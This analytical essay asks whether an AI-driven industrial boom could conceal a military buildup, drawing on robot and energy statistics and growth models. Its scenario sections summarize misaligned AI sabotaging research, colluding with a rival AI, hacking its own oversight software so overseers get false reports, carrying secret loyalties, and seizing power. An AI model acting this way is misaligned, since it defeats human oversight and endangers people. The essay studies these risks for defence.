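# Whether a dangerous military buildup could hide inside an AI-driven economic boom

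## The argument and the economy it applies to

A concealed military buildup is the gathering of armed force behind some other activity, usually civilian industry. Governments have long looked for such buildups by tracking their rivals' steel, fuel, machine tools and skilled workers. A newer worry is that if AI systems come to run factories and direct robots, civilian industry could grow so fast that a state, a group of people or an AI system could assemble the means to seize power within it while appearing to be just another growing business. Nobody has observed an AI-driven buildup like this. The worry rests on an argument whose conditions the current economy only partly meets.

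Some vocabulary first. *Threatening capacity* means factories, machines, energy or stocks that give their controller the means to overpower others by force. *Commercial capacity* means the same kinds of assets, built and used to serve paying customers. A *defender* is any government, alliance or institution that tries to notice a buildup in time to stop it. With those words the argument runs:

1. Taking power by force requires threatening capacity, which is physical.
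2. Building it takes time and leaves traces, such as orders for motors, new grid connections and trucks at a gate.
3. Defenders notice traces by comparing them with a *baseline*, the level and growth of economic activity that they treat as normal.
4. An AI-driven boom raises the baseline and makes it erratic.
5. So the traces of a buildup may pass as growth.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publisher labels rough, describes robot factories that build more robot factories. According to the note, a nation that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage this way, and "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure." The argument does not cover takeovers that need no new factories, such as a coup by an existing army or an attack on computer networks. It also leaves open how much capacity a takeover would need.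 Even a modest boom would easily hide a few thousand machines, if that were enough to disable a government, but the capacity to match a national army would be a noticeable share of almost any economy.

A trace helps a defender only if it is more likely when a buildup is under way than when it is not. Such a trace is a *signature*, and whether something counts as one depends on what else is happening at the time. A 200-megawatt grid connection to a windowless building in farmland would have puzzled an analyst in 2010. In 2026, a building with the same connection is probably a data center.

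*Warning time* is the interval between the first usable sign of a buildup and the point after which nobody can stop it. Suppose a builder needs twenty-four months and the defender gets the first usable sign in month eighteen. That leaves six months to check the sign, argue about it and act. A boom could shorten that time because other economic activity would obscure the sign for longer and faster factories would finish the buildup sooner.

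The weakest step seems to be the claim that defenders detect a buildup by comparison. They often do, but a defector with blueprints, an intercepted message or an inspector who opens the right crate can give them direct evidence, which is just as strong however much the economy grows.

Growth in civilian industry could hide a military buildup only if weapons plants also resembled civilian ones. The overlap comes from *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military applications. How easily an observer can tell the two uses apart varies widely by technology, and robots look like a hard case. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, summarizes an argument by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked in military hardware production at Airbus. He argues that fighting machines, whether four-legged robots, aircraft or boats, draw on the same manufacturing base as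 other robots and share their batteries, sensors and actuators (the parts that turn power into motion). Urbanski also expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight directly. This would make it harder for a defender to recognize military robots, because civilian delivery robots also carry supplies.

### Three builders and what each must hide

A builder may need to hide the assets, their purpose, or who controls them. Which of these it is depends on who is building.

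A state can build factories openly and in its own name. It has land, police and the legal right to keep foreigners out, and its neighbors expect it to own robots. It mainly has to hide the purpose of these assets from foreign governments and perhaps from its own legislature. It may also hide some of the assets if their number alone would breach a treaty or alarm a neighbor.

A company, or a faction such as a clique of officers, operates under laws it does not make, and tax officials, safety inspectors and employees walk through its buildings. A company with real customers can own a large plant openly, so again it has to hide only what the plant is for. A faction with no business reason to own a robot plant must also hide its control of the plant by acting through firms that have one.

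A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, cannot legally own property, so every deed carries the name of a person or a company. The plant may be real and profitable, and its human owners may sincerely believe that it exists to make money, unaware that the decisions serve the AI. The owners are then among the defenders and have the closest access to the evidence, but they have little reason to look for it as long as the plant is profitable. The AI would also need physical labor. Vision of Humanity cites a finding by Stanford researchers that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks, so for now much of the work would fall to human employees, any of whom might disclose what they know.

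A military buildup could hide its assets, its purpose or who controls it. For example, a plant might declare an output of 50,000 delivery robots a year but make 60,000 and store the other 10,000 in a rented warehouse. If the plant belongs to a state firm that openly supplies the army, everyone knows the owner and the purpose, and only the assets are secret. In a second case, the plant makes exactly 50,000 robots, all of them go to grocers, and the owner is a well-known company, but the chassis has a mounting point and a spare power line that no grocer needs. Anyone can count these robots in the street, but their purpose is secret. In a third case, the count is right and the robots have no odd parts, but the person on the company register is not the one who can send new software to all of them at once. That could be a hidden investor or the AI system that runs the plant. Control is secret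 in this case, and the purpose may not exist yet.

Counting the equipment in warehouses would reveal a surplus but nothing else. An engineer who took the equipment apart might find a mounting point for weapons, but neither inspection would reveal who controls the software.

Such a plant would operate in an already busy market. Sales of professional service robots, which include delivery machines, rose 24 percent in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to the *press releases* (2026) of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Total sales rose by about 48,000 from the year before, and ten thousand robots in a warehouse would equal roughly a fifth of that increase.

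### The boom in late 2026

Most of the money in the AI boom goes into data centers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with $800 billion or more projected for 2026. A representative 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The companies can no longer fund all this from their own cash flow, so they increasingly lease from developers, infrastructure funds and special-purpose vehicles (companies that exist to hold one asset or one debt). This separates the users of the computers from the owners. The arrangement is convenient for anyone who wants to hide control, because project finance now routinely produces unfamiliar companies that own large buildings with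 heavy power use.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That is already more than the telecom and fiber buildout of the late 1990s. Yet when he simulates the buildout in the Federal Reserve's large economic model, it raises GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the stock market boom added. The effect is small because, of the 1.3 percent of GDP spent above the earlier trend, about one percentage point went to imported equipment.

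GDP is probably the wrong measure here, though, because it subtracts imports, while a customs officer, grid operator or satellite analyst sees the gross flow of equipment and construction. The baseline they see has moved by much more than 0.3 percent.

American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Data centers and their equipment, at 2.5 percent of GDP, therefore make up very roughly an eighth of private investment. Furman finds that, after adjustment for construction costs, spending on factory construction fell 22 percent over the past year and spending on warehouses fell 13 percent. Spending on power construction, which includes oil and gas, rose 6 percent, and some of that probably serves data centers. In March, IMF (2026) analysis had already described a "two-speed expansion", with AI-intensive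 sectors growing quickly while construction and manufacturing lagged. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on aggregate productivity still appears small.

In the United States the boom is in data centers, with no visible share for general manufacturing, and this limits the argument considerably for now. Data-center growth helps hide things that resemble data centers, such as large power connections, cooling equipment, chip purchases and guarded buildings. It does little to hide a factory that makes motors or vehicles. Because factory construction is falling, a large new factory of that kind should stand out more than it would have two years ago.

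Electricity use shows a similar concentration. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and that consumption by AI-focused ones grew 50 percent. Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's newer outlook puts the total at about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and demand grew 3 percent that year, with 3.6 percent forecast for 2026. Data centers therefore account for about 1.7 percent of world electricity use and about a twelfth of its growth in 2025. In China, where the IEA expects demand to rise 5.5 percent in 2026, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates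 as markets navigate energy price shocks* cites manufacturing and electric-car charging as sources of growth. A cluster of data centers would help hide a nearby plant that used a lot of power, but national and world totals would give it little cover.

A military buildup may be quite easy to hide near such a cluster, because power demand there is erratic as well as high. The IEA tracks the most advanced AI data centers by satellite and finds that their capacity more than tripled in eighteen months. Many announced projects will never get built. Developers of the rest often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and then add servers over time, so the real peak load is uncertain. A site that draws half its permitted power for a year and then doubles its draw could simply be adding servers. Outsiders can seldom check, because open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's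 electricity consumption.

In general manufacturing, China is installing the most robots. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9 percent, and installed more than 600,000 during the year, up 11 percent, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of those, 59 percent of the total and 20 percent more than in 2024. The United States installed almost 38,500. Some Chinese plants are already close to the automated factory the argument describes. *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026), an opinion piece from China-US Focus, gives the example of a Chang'an car factory in Chongqing with more than two thousand coordinated robots.

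This industrial growth is real and broad, but it is not explosive, and AI is only one of its causes. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the IFR expects Chinese demand to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year on average through 2029, and that it names an aging population and labor shortages as continuing drivers. The world's stock of industrial robots took a little under seven years to double. Forethought put the previous doubling at six years, so there is no sign of acceleration yet. Some forecasts of automated growth allow for a much faster doubling, in about a year.

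Robot installations can jump in one industry even when the total is steady. Xinhua's breakdown of the Chinese figures shows that installations in metal and machinery, the industry closest to arms making, rose 44 percent in one year to 78,700, an increase of about 24,000 robots. Germany, Europe's largest robot market, installed fewer than 25,000 in all of 2025. A defender who wanted to treat a sudden jump in metalworking robots as a sign of a military buildup would first have had to explain this increase.

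Humanoid robots are the part of the boom where growth looks explosive, but their shipment data are also the least reliable. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a count by the market research firm IDC of nearly 25,000 worldwide, up 432 percent from a year earlier, with China at about 78 percent. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports another industry count, in which China shipped more than 40,000 and held 97 percent of the market. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months of the year passed 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов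 превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

These quantities are small compared with the 5 million industrial robots. Some of the disagreement may be due to definitions, such as which machines count as humanoid and when a robot counts as shipped. Still, the highest count for those six months is more than twice the lowest. A gap like this can arise without anyone hiding robots, and it is at least twice the size of the 10,000-robot surplus in the imaginary warehouse.

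## Scenarios of a buildup inside an automated economy

The most detailed accounts of an AI-driven buildup are scenarios, invented histories in which each step is meant to follow plausibly from the last. Writing one requires deciding what the builder keeps secret, from whom, and why the defenders fail. In the best-known scenarios, the factories and weapons are mostly in plain view, and the secret is who or what directs them.

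### The race ending of AI 2027

The fullest scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. In the "race" ending, one of two, a misaligned superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) runs an industrial boom for two years, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

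The critical events come before the boom. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the company's newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that could expose it. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It might already be able to stage a coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it gathers influence instead.

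In 2028, Agent-5 justifies a buildup by convincing the US military that China is using AI to develop new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons that can counter them within a few months. DeepCent's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. By then, the two AIs have agreed to support each other against the humans.

Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives regulations and AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of factory construction. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it makes more factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, about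 twenty times the rate at which the world's factories installed industrial robots in 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the zones a doubling time (the time in which their economy becomes twice as large) of about a year if they had to supply themselves, and less because they can trade with everyone else. Whether suppliers of parts could keep up is one of the questions that Denain and Rivière (2026) take up in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

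In 2029 the two governments, now heavily armed, agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Because both AIs were misaligned, the successor is too. More zones open around the world. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill most of the survivors.

Hardly any of the industrial buildup is secret. The two governments want the weapons, investors pay for the zones, and the rest of the world watches in horror. By 2029 everyone knows that the machines would overpower them if the AIs turned hostile. The generals sincerely intend the weapons for their stated purpose, defense against a rival. But the AI directing the factories secretly has aims of its own, which a foreign analyst could not discover even from a correct count of every drone.

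The biological weapons are the exception, because the boom does provide cover for them. Consensus-1 must have prepared them somewhere, and a small laboratory would be easy to miss in zones full of new laboratories that no regulator visits. But an ordinary biotech industry might also hide a laboratory that small.

The boom is useful to the AI mainly because it makes humans unnecessary. In an interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that the AI waits until 2030 to be extremely sure of having a self-sufficient base, with its own power plants, chip factories and robot factories. He adds that the team did not think much about the exact timing. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, before the *industrial explosion*, the rapid multiplication of robot factories. The scenario therefore allows about three months of warning, from the first signs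 of sabotage to the end of 2027, all of it before the first zone opens.

*AI 2027* supports the argument about concealment less than one might expect. Its defenders do get a usable warning sign, but they lose because six out of ten officials think falling behind China is the greater danger. After that, the Pentagon gets its picture of Chinese weapons from Agent-5, so the AI behind the buildup is also telling the defenders how much arming is normal.

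### Shulman's account, in which robots come late

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview on Patel's podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman explains why he expects control to fail before any robot army appears. Developers evaluate what their AI systems do and train away behavior they dislike. An AI that was piloting robots to shoot people would have been doing forbidden things for some time. Training would have corrected it if anyone had noticed, so the correction must have broken down before the robots attacked.

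Correcting an AI depends on software, both to adjust it in response to feedback and to inspect its internal workings. An AI that could hack the servers it runs on could alter all of that software, and its overseers would go on receiving favorable reports. Shulman compares the result to a Potemkin village, a false front. He therefore thinks defenders should mainly watch the software controls over AIs' goals and behavior.

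The scenario depends on how long the AI waits before acting. If it acts early, it has few machines, so it relies on methods that need more knowledge than equipment, such as hacking, theft and biological weapons. Shulman doubts that theft could pay for much of an army. Tens of billions of dollars could hire people for quiet illegal jobs, but would not buy a nation-scale military. An AI able to kill most of a country's citizens with a biological weapon could demand that the government leave it alone while it builds robot infrastructure. The government would know about the factories but be afraid to bomb them.

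If the AI waits, humans build the robots for it. Governments that distrust each other expand their industry and automate their armed forces, until one day the largely automated military disobeys an order. Shulman points out that the AI would not need a formal military, because it would also be operating the civilian robots. As in *AI 2027*, counting the machines would not have helped. The checks on the software fail because AI systems designed them to be vulnerable.

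According to Shulman, an AI might move early because, while it waits, someone might discover it or its developers might replace it with a newer system that has different goals. These reasons suggest that a long concealed buildup is risky for the builder even when nobody is looking for factories.

Shulman also describes a deal in which physical concealment could matter more. A misbehaving AI might offer advanced technology to a country that has fallen behind, such as North Korea, in return for workers and sites where it could build robots or server farms. Other governments could not easily inspect those sites. But a sudden industrial boom in a poor and isolated country would stand out, so growth would help hide the buildup only if similar countries were booming too.

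### A human faction with secretly loyal AI

A human could also seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe AI systems with *secret loyalties*, which appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. For example, the head of an AI company might replace most researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. The army might eventually buy, test and deploy robots designed by these systems, and years later the robots would surround the seat of government on his orders.

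In this scenario, as in the third delivery-robot example, control of the robots is hidden. The army knows exactly how many robots it has and what they are for, but its audit misses their secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues worry that the auditors might have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the system and its training data. They do not claim that secret loyalties must be harder to detect than to insert. At the time of writing, they thought it would be very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, and that the deception developers could train into AI was basic and easy to discover.

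They also describe a "rapid, secret build-out of military force", the scenario closest to the argument about growth. A private army is hard to hide today because it takes many people a long time to build, and some of them will talk. If AI could design the weapons and robots could make them, there might be no one to reveal the project. A head of state could abuse procurement procedures to equip a personal guard, or a company could build a huge civilian industry and later convert it to make weapons.

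In their example of the second route, a company with trillions of dollars in revenues and investments builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which neutralize key military and government officials. The government could see the factories all along, and the plan to use them for a coup may not have existed until the government acted. The government loses because the company moves faster. Antitrust cases often take years, while the company needs only the time its factories take to switch products. The history of wartime conversion gives some idea of how long that might be.

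The company could also use subsidiaries, firms owned by allies and misleading accounts to look smaller. This fully counts as concealment within commercial growth, but it hides the size and ownership of an industry that really does serve customers. Davidson and colleagues call it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to set out from the start to build an army in secret.

A force need not be large to seize power. Sixty troops carried out a coup in Dahomey in 1967, and 10 soldiers did so in Ghana in 1981. A boom could easily hide enough drones to match forces of that size. But those soldiers succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene, and it is doubtful that an army would stand aside for a company's drones as it did for fellow soldiers. The number of machines needed would depend heavily on whether the army intervened.

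In these scenarios, builders hide only assets that nobody in authority has approved. An AI that advises the president can get approval, and so can a company with customers. The scenarios tend to give builders this easier route, which may be why hidden factories are so rare in them. A builder that could not get approval would have more to hide and would also start out weaker.

### How much weight the scenarios can bear

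Authors choose their scenarios rather than sampling them from possible futures. Shulman partly disagrees. He argues that if a takeover is likely, it should not be hard to outline roughly how it might go, and he compares this to drawing samples from a distribution. That seems right as a test of whether a takeover is conceivable. But authors can write only the scenarios they can imagine, and any scenario that ends in takeover has to include defenders who fail, so even ten of them would not show that defenders usually fail.

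Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they were not aiming for any particular ending, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This process should make their scenario more coherent, but a coherent scenario can still be improbable. A scenario that requires five events, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, has about a 17 percent chance of happening. To make the scenario concrete, the team had to pick specific goals for the AI, and Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

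Lifland told Filan that a story made only of the most likely events would be too calm. If something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few such surprises, which could just as well include accidents that expose the AI as breakthroughs that help it.

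The record of *AI 2027* so far provides little evidence about its factory forecasts. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But *AI 2027* warned that its forecasts through 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones, and it places the zones and robots in 2028.

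A more serious objection is that the scenarios assume captured institutions. By the time factories go up in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it and advises most senior officials. Some people warn that it is gathering power, but nobody listens. DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. Detecting the buildup would make little difference under these conditions, because anyone who could act on a warning already defers to the AI. Other governments are less captured and can see the weapons, but *AI 2027* gives them no way to stop the buildup. We cannot learn from the story whether anyone could uncover a hidden factory, because nobody in it needs to find one.

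This might change if AI improved more slowly. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year. Lifland's median estimate for this step is now two years, but his 80th percentile is ten years or more. If it took ten years, robot factories might multiply while human officials were still in charge, and an AI or a faction would have to hide its preparations from them. The argument about concealment matters most in this scenario, which neither ending of *AI 2027* describes.

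The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 when the scenario came out and later moved to about 2030. Lifland's own median was about 2035. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again. These dates are for software, and factories could follow quickly or slowly. Lifland has also said that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 percent, since keeping them alive would take few of its resources.

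### Scenarios in which defenders notice

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee heeds the warnings and slows down, and OpenBrain switches to a safer method of building AI. The defenders again notice the AI's behavior before there are any robots to count. Lifland says the team tried to write a version that would still end well if a few months' delay were not enough, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

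The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, covers factories in more detail. Published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Special economic zones return, but with the opposite function. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the countries in the deal confine AI-enabled industry to the zones, monitor it there much as they monitor data centers, and let the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots.

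A rule restricting robot factories to agreed zones would help defenders a great deal, because any factory outside the zones would break the agreement. Defenders would not have to judge whether it was making too much or making the wrong thing, and no one could explain it away as ordinary growth.

Defenders would still have to count the robots inside the zones. At fourfold annual growth, the number would double every six months. Even a 1% error in a count of 80 million could conceal a force of 800,000 robots, more than the roughly 600,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. Disputes over how to define "robot" are also likely, according to the review.

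*AI 2040* considers cheating, and *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a covert Chinese project to build human-level AI would very likely fail if verification works as planned. The LessWrong review is more cautious about this forecast because it depends on uncertain guesses about how much computing power the project would need. A secret weapons plant would be a different problem because it might need few advanced chips and could use machines that the agreement allows.

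AI might help defenders find a hidden buildup. In a note on treaties, Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that either side of an agreement could easily hide data centers. But they argue that once most of a country's computers ran AI systems committed to the treaty, those systems would search for the hidden data centers. This works only if the systems are really committed to the treaty, and in the race ending they are not.

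The agreement would also need candor from the governments that signed it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China is very capable of financing infrastructure and mobilizing industry, but much less suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure of military-linked activity. Without that disclosure, inspectors could still count the robots in a Chinese zone, but they would find it harder to learn which ones the army planned to use.

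## Models of how fast an automated economy could grow

The special economic zones in *AI 2027* double in about a year, and researchers who have estimated how fast an automated economy could grow mostly get a similar figure. They assume that AI can already do almost any job, including controlling robots, and calculate how quickly factories could then build more factories. The growth rate matters for concealment because a weapons program of fixed size would be a shrinking share of an economy that kept doubling.

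### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to start multiplying only after AI has automated most mental work. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, whereas building millions of robots takes years.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, humans still do the physical work, while AI monitors them through cameras and microphones and tells them how to do it better. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, firms would operate three times as efficiently, and the manual workforce would double as people left office jobs. Workers would see everything their plant made, but might not know what it was for.

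In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and a network of factories can make every part of itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, atomic-scale machines do the building. These machines could multiply much faster because small things take less time to make. Davidson and Hadshar base their speed limit on biology, where rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

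Forethought estimates how long the robot stock would take to double at the start of the second stage, with present-day machines and unlimited AI to run them. One estimate begins with American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of factories and machines it used. If all that output consisted of more factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Building a complex factory often takes more than a year, and the calculation leaves out labor, which is roughly half the cost. But automated plants could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, the estimated doubling time is a year or less.

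The other estimate is based on how quickly a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average efficiency might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of an existing factory, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require new factories within weeks. Allowing for new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

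*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates a payback time of under six months, and adds that such returns would attract outside investors, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would allow. However, more investment would not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete. Davidson and Hadshar give the payback method less weight than their other method. After considering how the real world would differ from their example, they settle on "a few years, rather than months or decades", a less precise estimate than their headline figure of about one year.

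Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, the robot stock would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

### Following the supply chain

A robot factory needs steel, which needs ore, coal and electricity, which need mines, power stations and more steel. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, traces these dependencies in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Neither of Forethought's estimates includes them. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

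Binder computes the *Von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. For example, an economy might have only one kind of machine, worth $100 and able to make $80 of goods a year. If $25 of that goes to materials and $5 to replacing worn-out parts, $50 is left for new machines, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.5 a year.

With many industries, their proportions matter too, because steel mills cannot expand without machine shops. Binder looks for the mix in which every industry can grow at the same rate, *g*, with *g* as high as possible:

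*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *A* is the materials used up per dollar of output, *D* is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *B* is the stock of equipment needed per dollar of annual output. The equation omits household consumption because the model assumes there is none. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate *g*.

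The data cover 398 American industries. The table shows the doubling times, in years, implied by Binder's growth rates. Each row adds a cost to those included in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Plants staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials, with free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
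| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Replacing workers with machines costs little in this model. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000, and it would do about $260,000 of work a year. Consumption affects the doubling time most. In the last row, people consume roughly half the output, and the doubling time nearly doubles.

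A separate calculation, which assumes free labor and uses coarser data, finds a doubling time between 1 and 1.8 years for most of the 18 OECD countries it covers. It leaves out China, which is not an OECD member but receives most of the world's new robots.

The fastest-growing economy would also produce a different mix of goods. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent of output, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. This shift probably matters more for concealment than the exact doubling time. The boom Binder models would consist largely of heavy industry, unlike the present boom in data centers, so it could hide a plant that makes motors or vehicles. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4 percent of output, so a defender who tracked only robots would be monitoring a small part of the economy.

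Today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and services and relatively few machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarizes a model of the changeover that groups the economy into 71 sectors. In the model, robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Electricity generation grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a great deal of equipment. It takes about four years to double, then two more to double again.

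The first years of the boom might be a bad time to buy equipment unnoticed. Investors would be outbidding each other for machine tools and construction workers. Anyone secretly building up a military would have to compete for them too, and suppliers with long waiting lists tend to know their customers.

Growth could also be faster than the table suggests. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder redesigns production for an economy in which robot labor is cheap. Factories drop the offices and services that exist only for human staff. They use cheaper machines that wear out sooner and revive methods from as far back as 1947 that needed more workers but less machinery. His central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

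He is least sure about the gains from better management, cheaper machines and extra labor. He attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between manufacturing plants to things AI could fix, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement errors. If he is right, Forethought's estimate of a threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high.

### Bottlenecks

A model that adds up dollars can miss a shortage of one component. Denain and Rivière looked for such shortages in robot production and found the most severe in precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The existing supply of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 a year if all of them went into humanoids.

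Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. Three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. The zones in *AI 2027* reach a higher rate two years earlier, but that rate includes robots of all kinds, and a superintelligence runs the zones. Denain and Rivière instead assume human managers and leave out robots that build robots.

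A parts shortage would make a secret buyer easier to notice. At current maximum production, an order for 100,000 humanoids would take 20 percent of the world's supply of some reducers, and other customers would ask where the parts had gone. If suppliers expanded tenfold, the same order would take 2 percent.

Construction time slows growth too. Denain and Rivière estimate that with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries. In Binder's model, when plants are staffed around the clock, a two-year delay before new buildings come into use raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

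Delays reduce growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster. In an economy with one kind of machine, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r*e<sup>−*gτ*</sup>, where *r* is the growth rate without any delay and *τ* is the delay in years. With a six-month delay, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year grows at 0.70. Doubling *r* to 2 raises the growth rate only to 1.13. A secret factory also has to wait for its walls and machines, so even a builder with excellent robots would have a visible building site for some months.

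Raw materials look like a weaker constraint. Copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, but mining is a small part of the economy and manufacturers can often use aluminum instead. Oil is the exception because, according to Binder, building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the reserves. Nuclear power, or solar power with batteries, could replace fossil fuels, but growth would be slower, with doubling times of about 1.4 to 1.9 years.

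Some economists expect tasks that machines cannot do to limit growth, because very fast progress on some tasks achieves little while others stay slow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth by 2023, even if the machines they already used had kept improving at the historical rate.

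Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can take over the tasks that remain. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This assumes that workers can learn the remaining jobs and either live near them or will move. But even if the expansion stalled at a tenth of that, defenders would have to look for a military buildup against a baseline of economic activity unlike any they had known.

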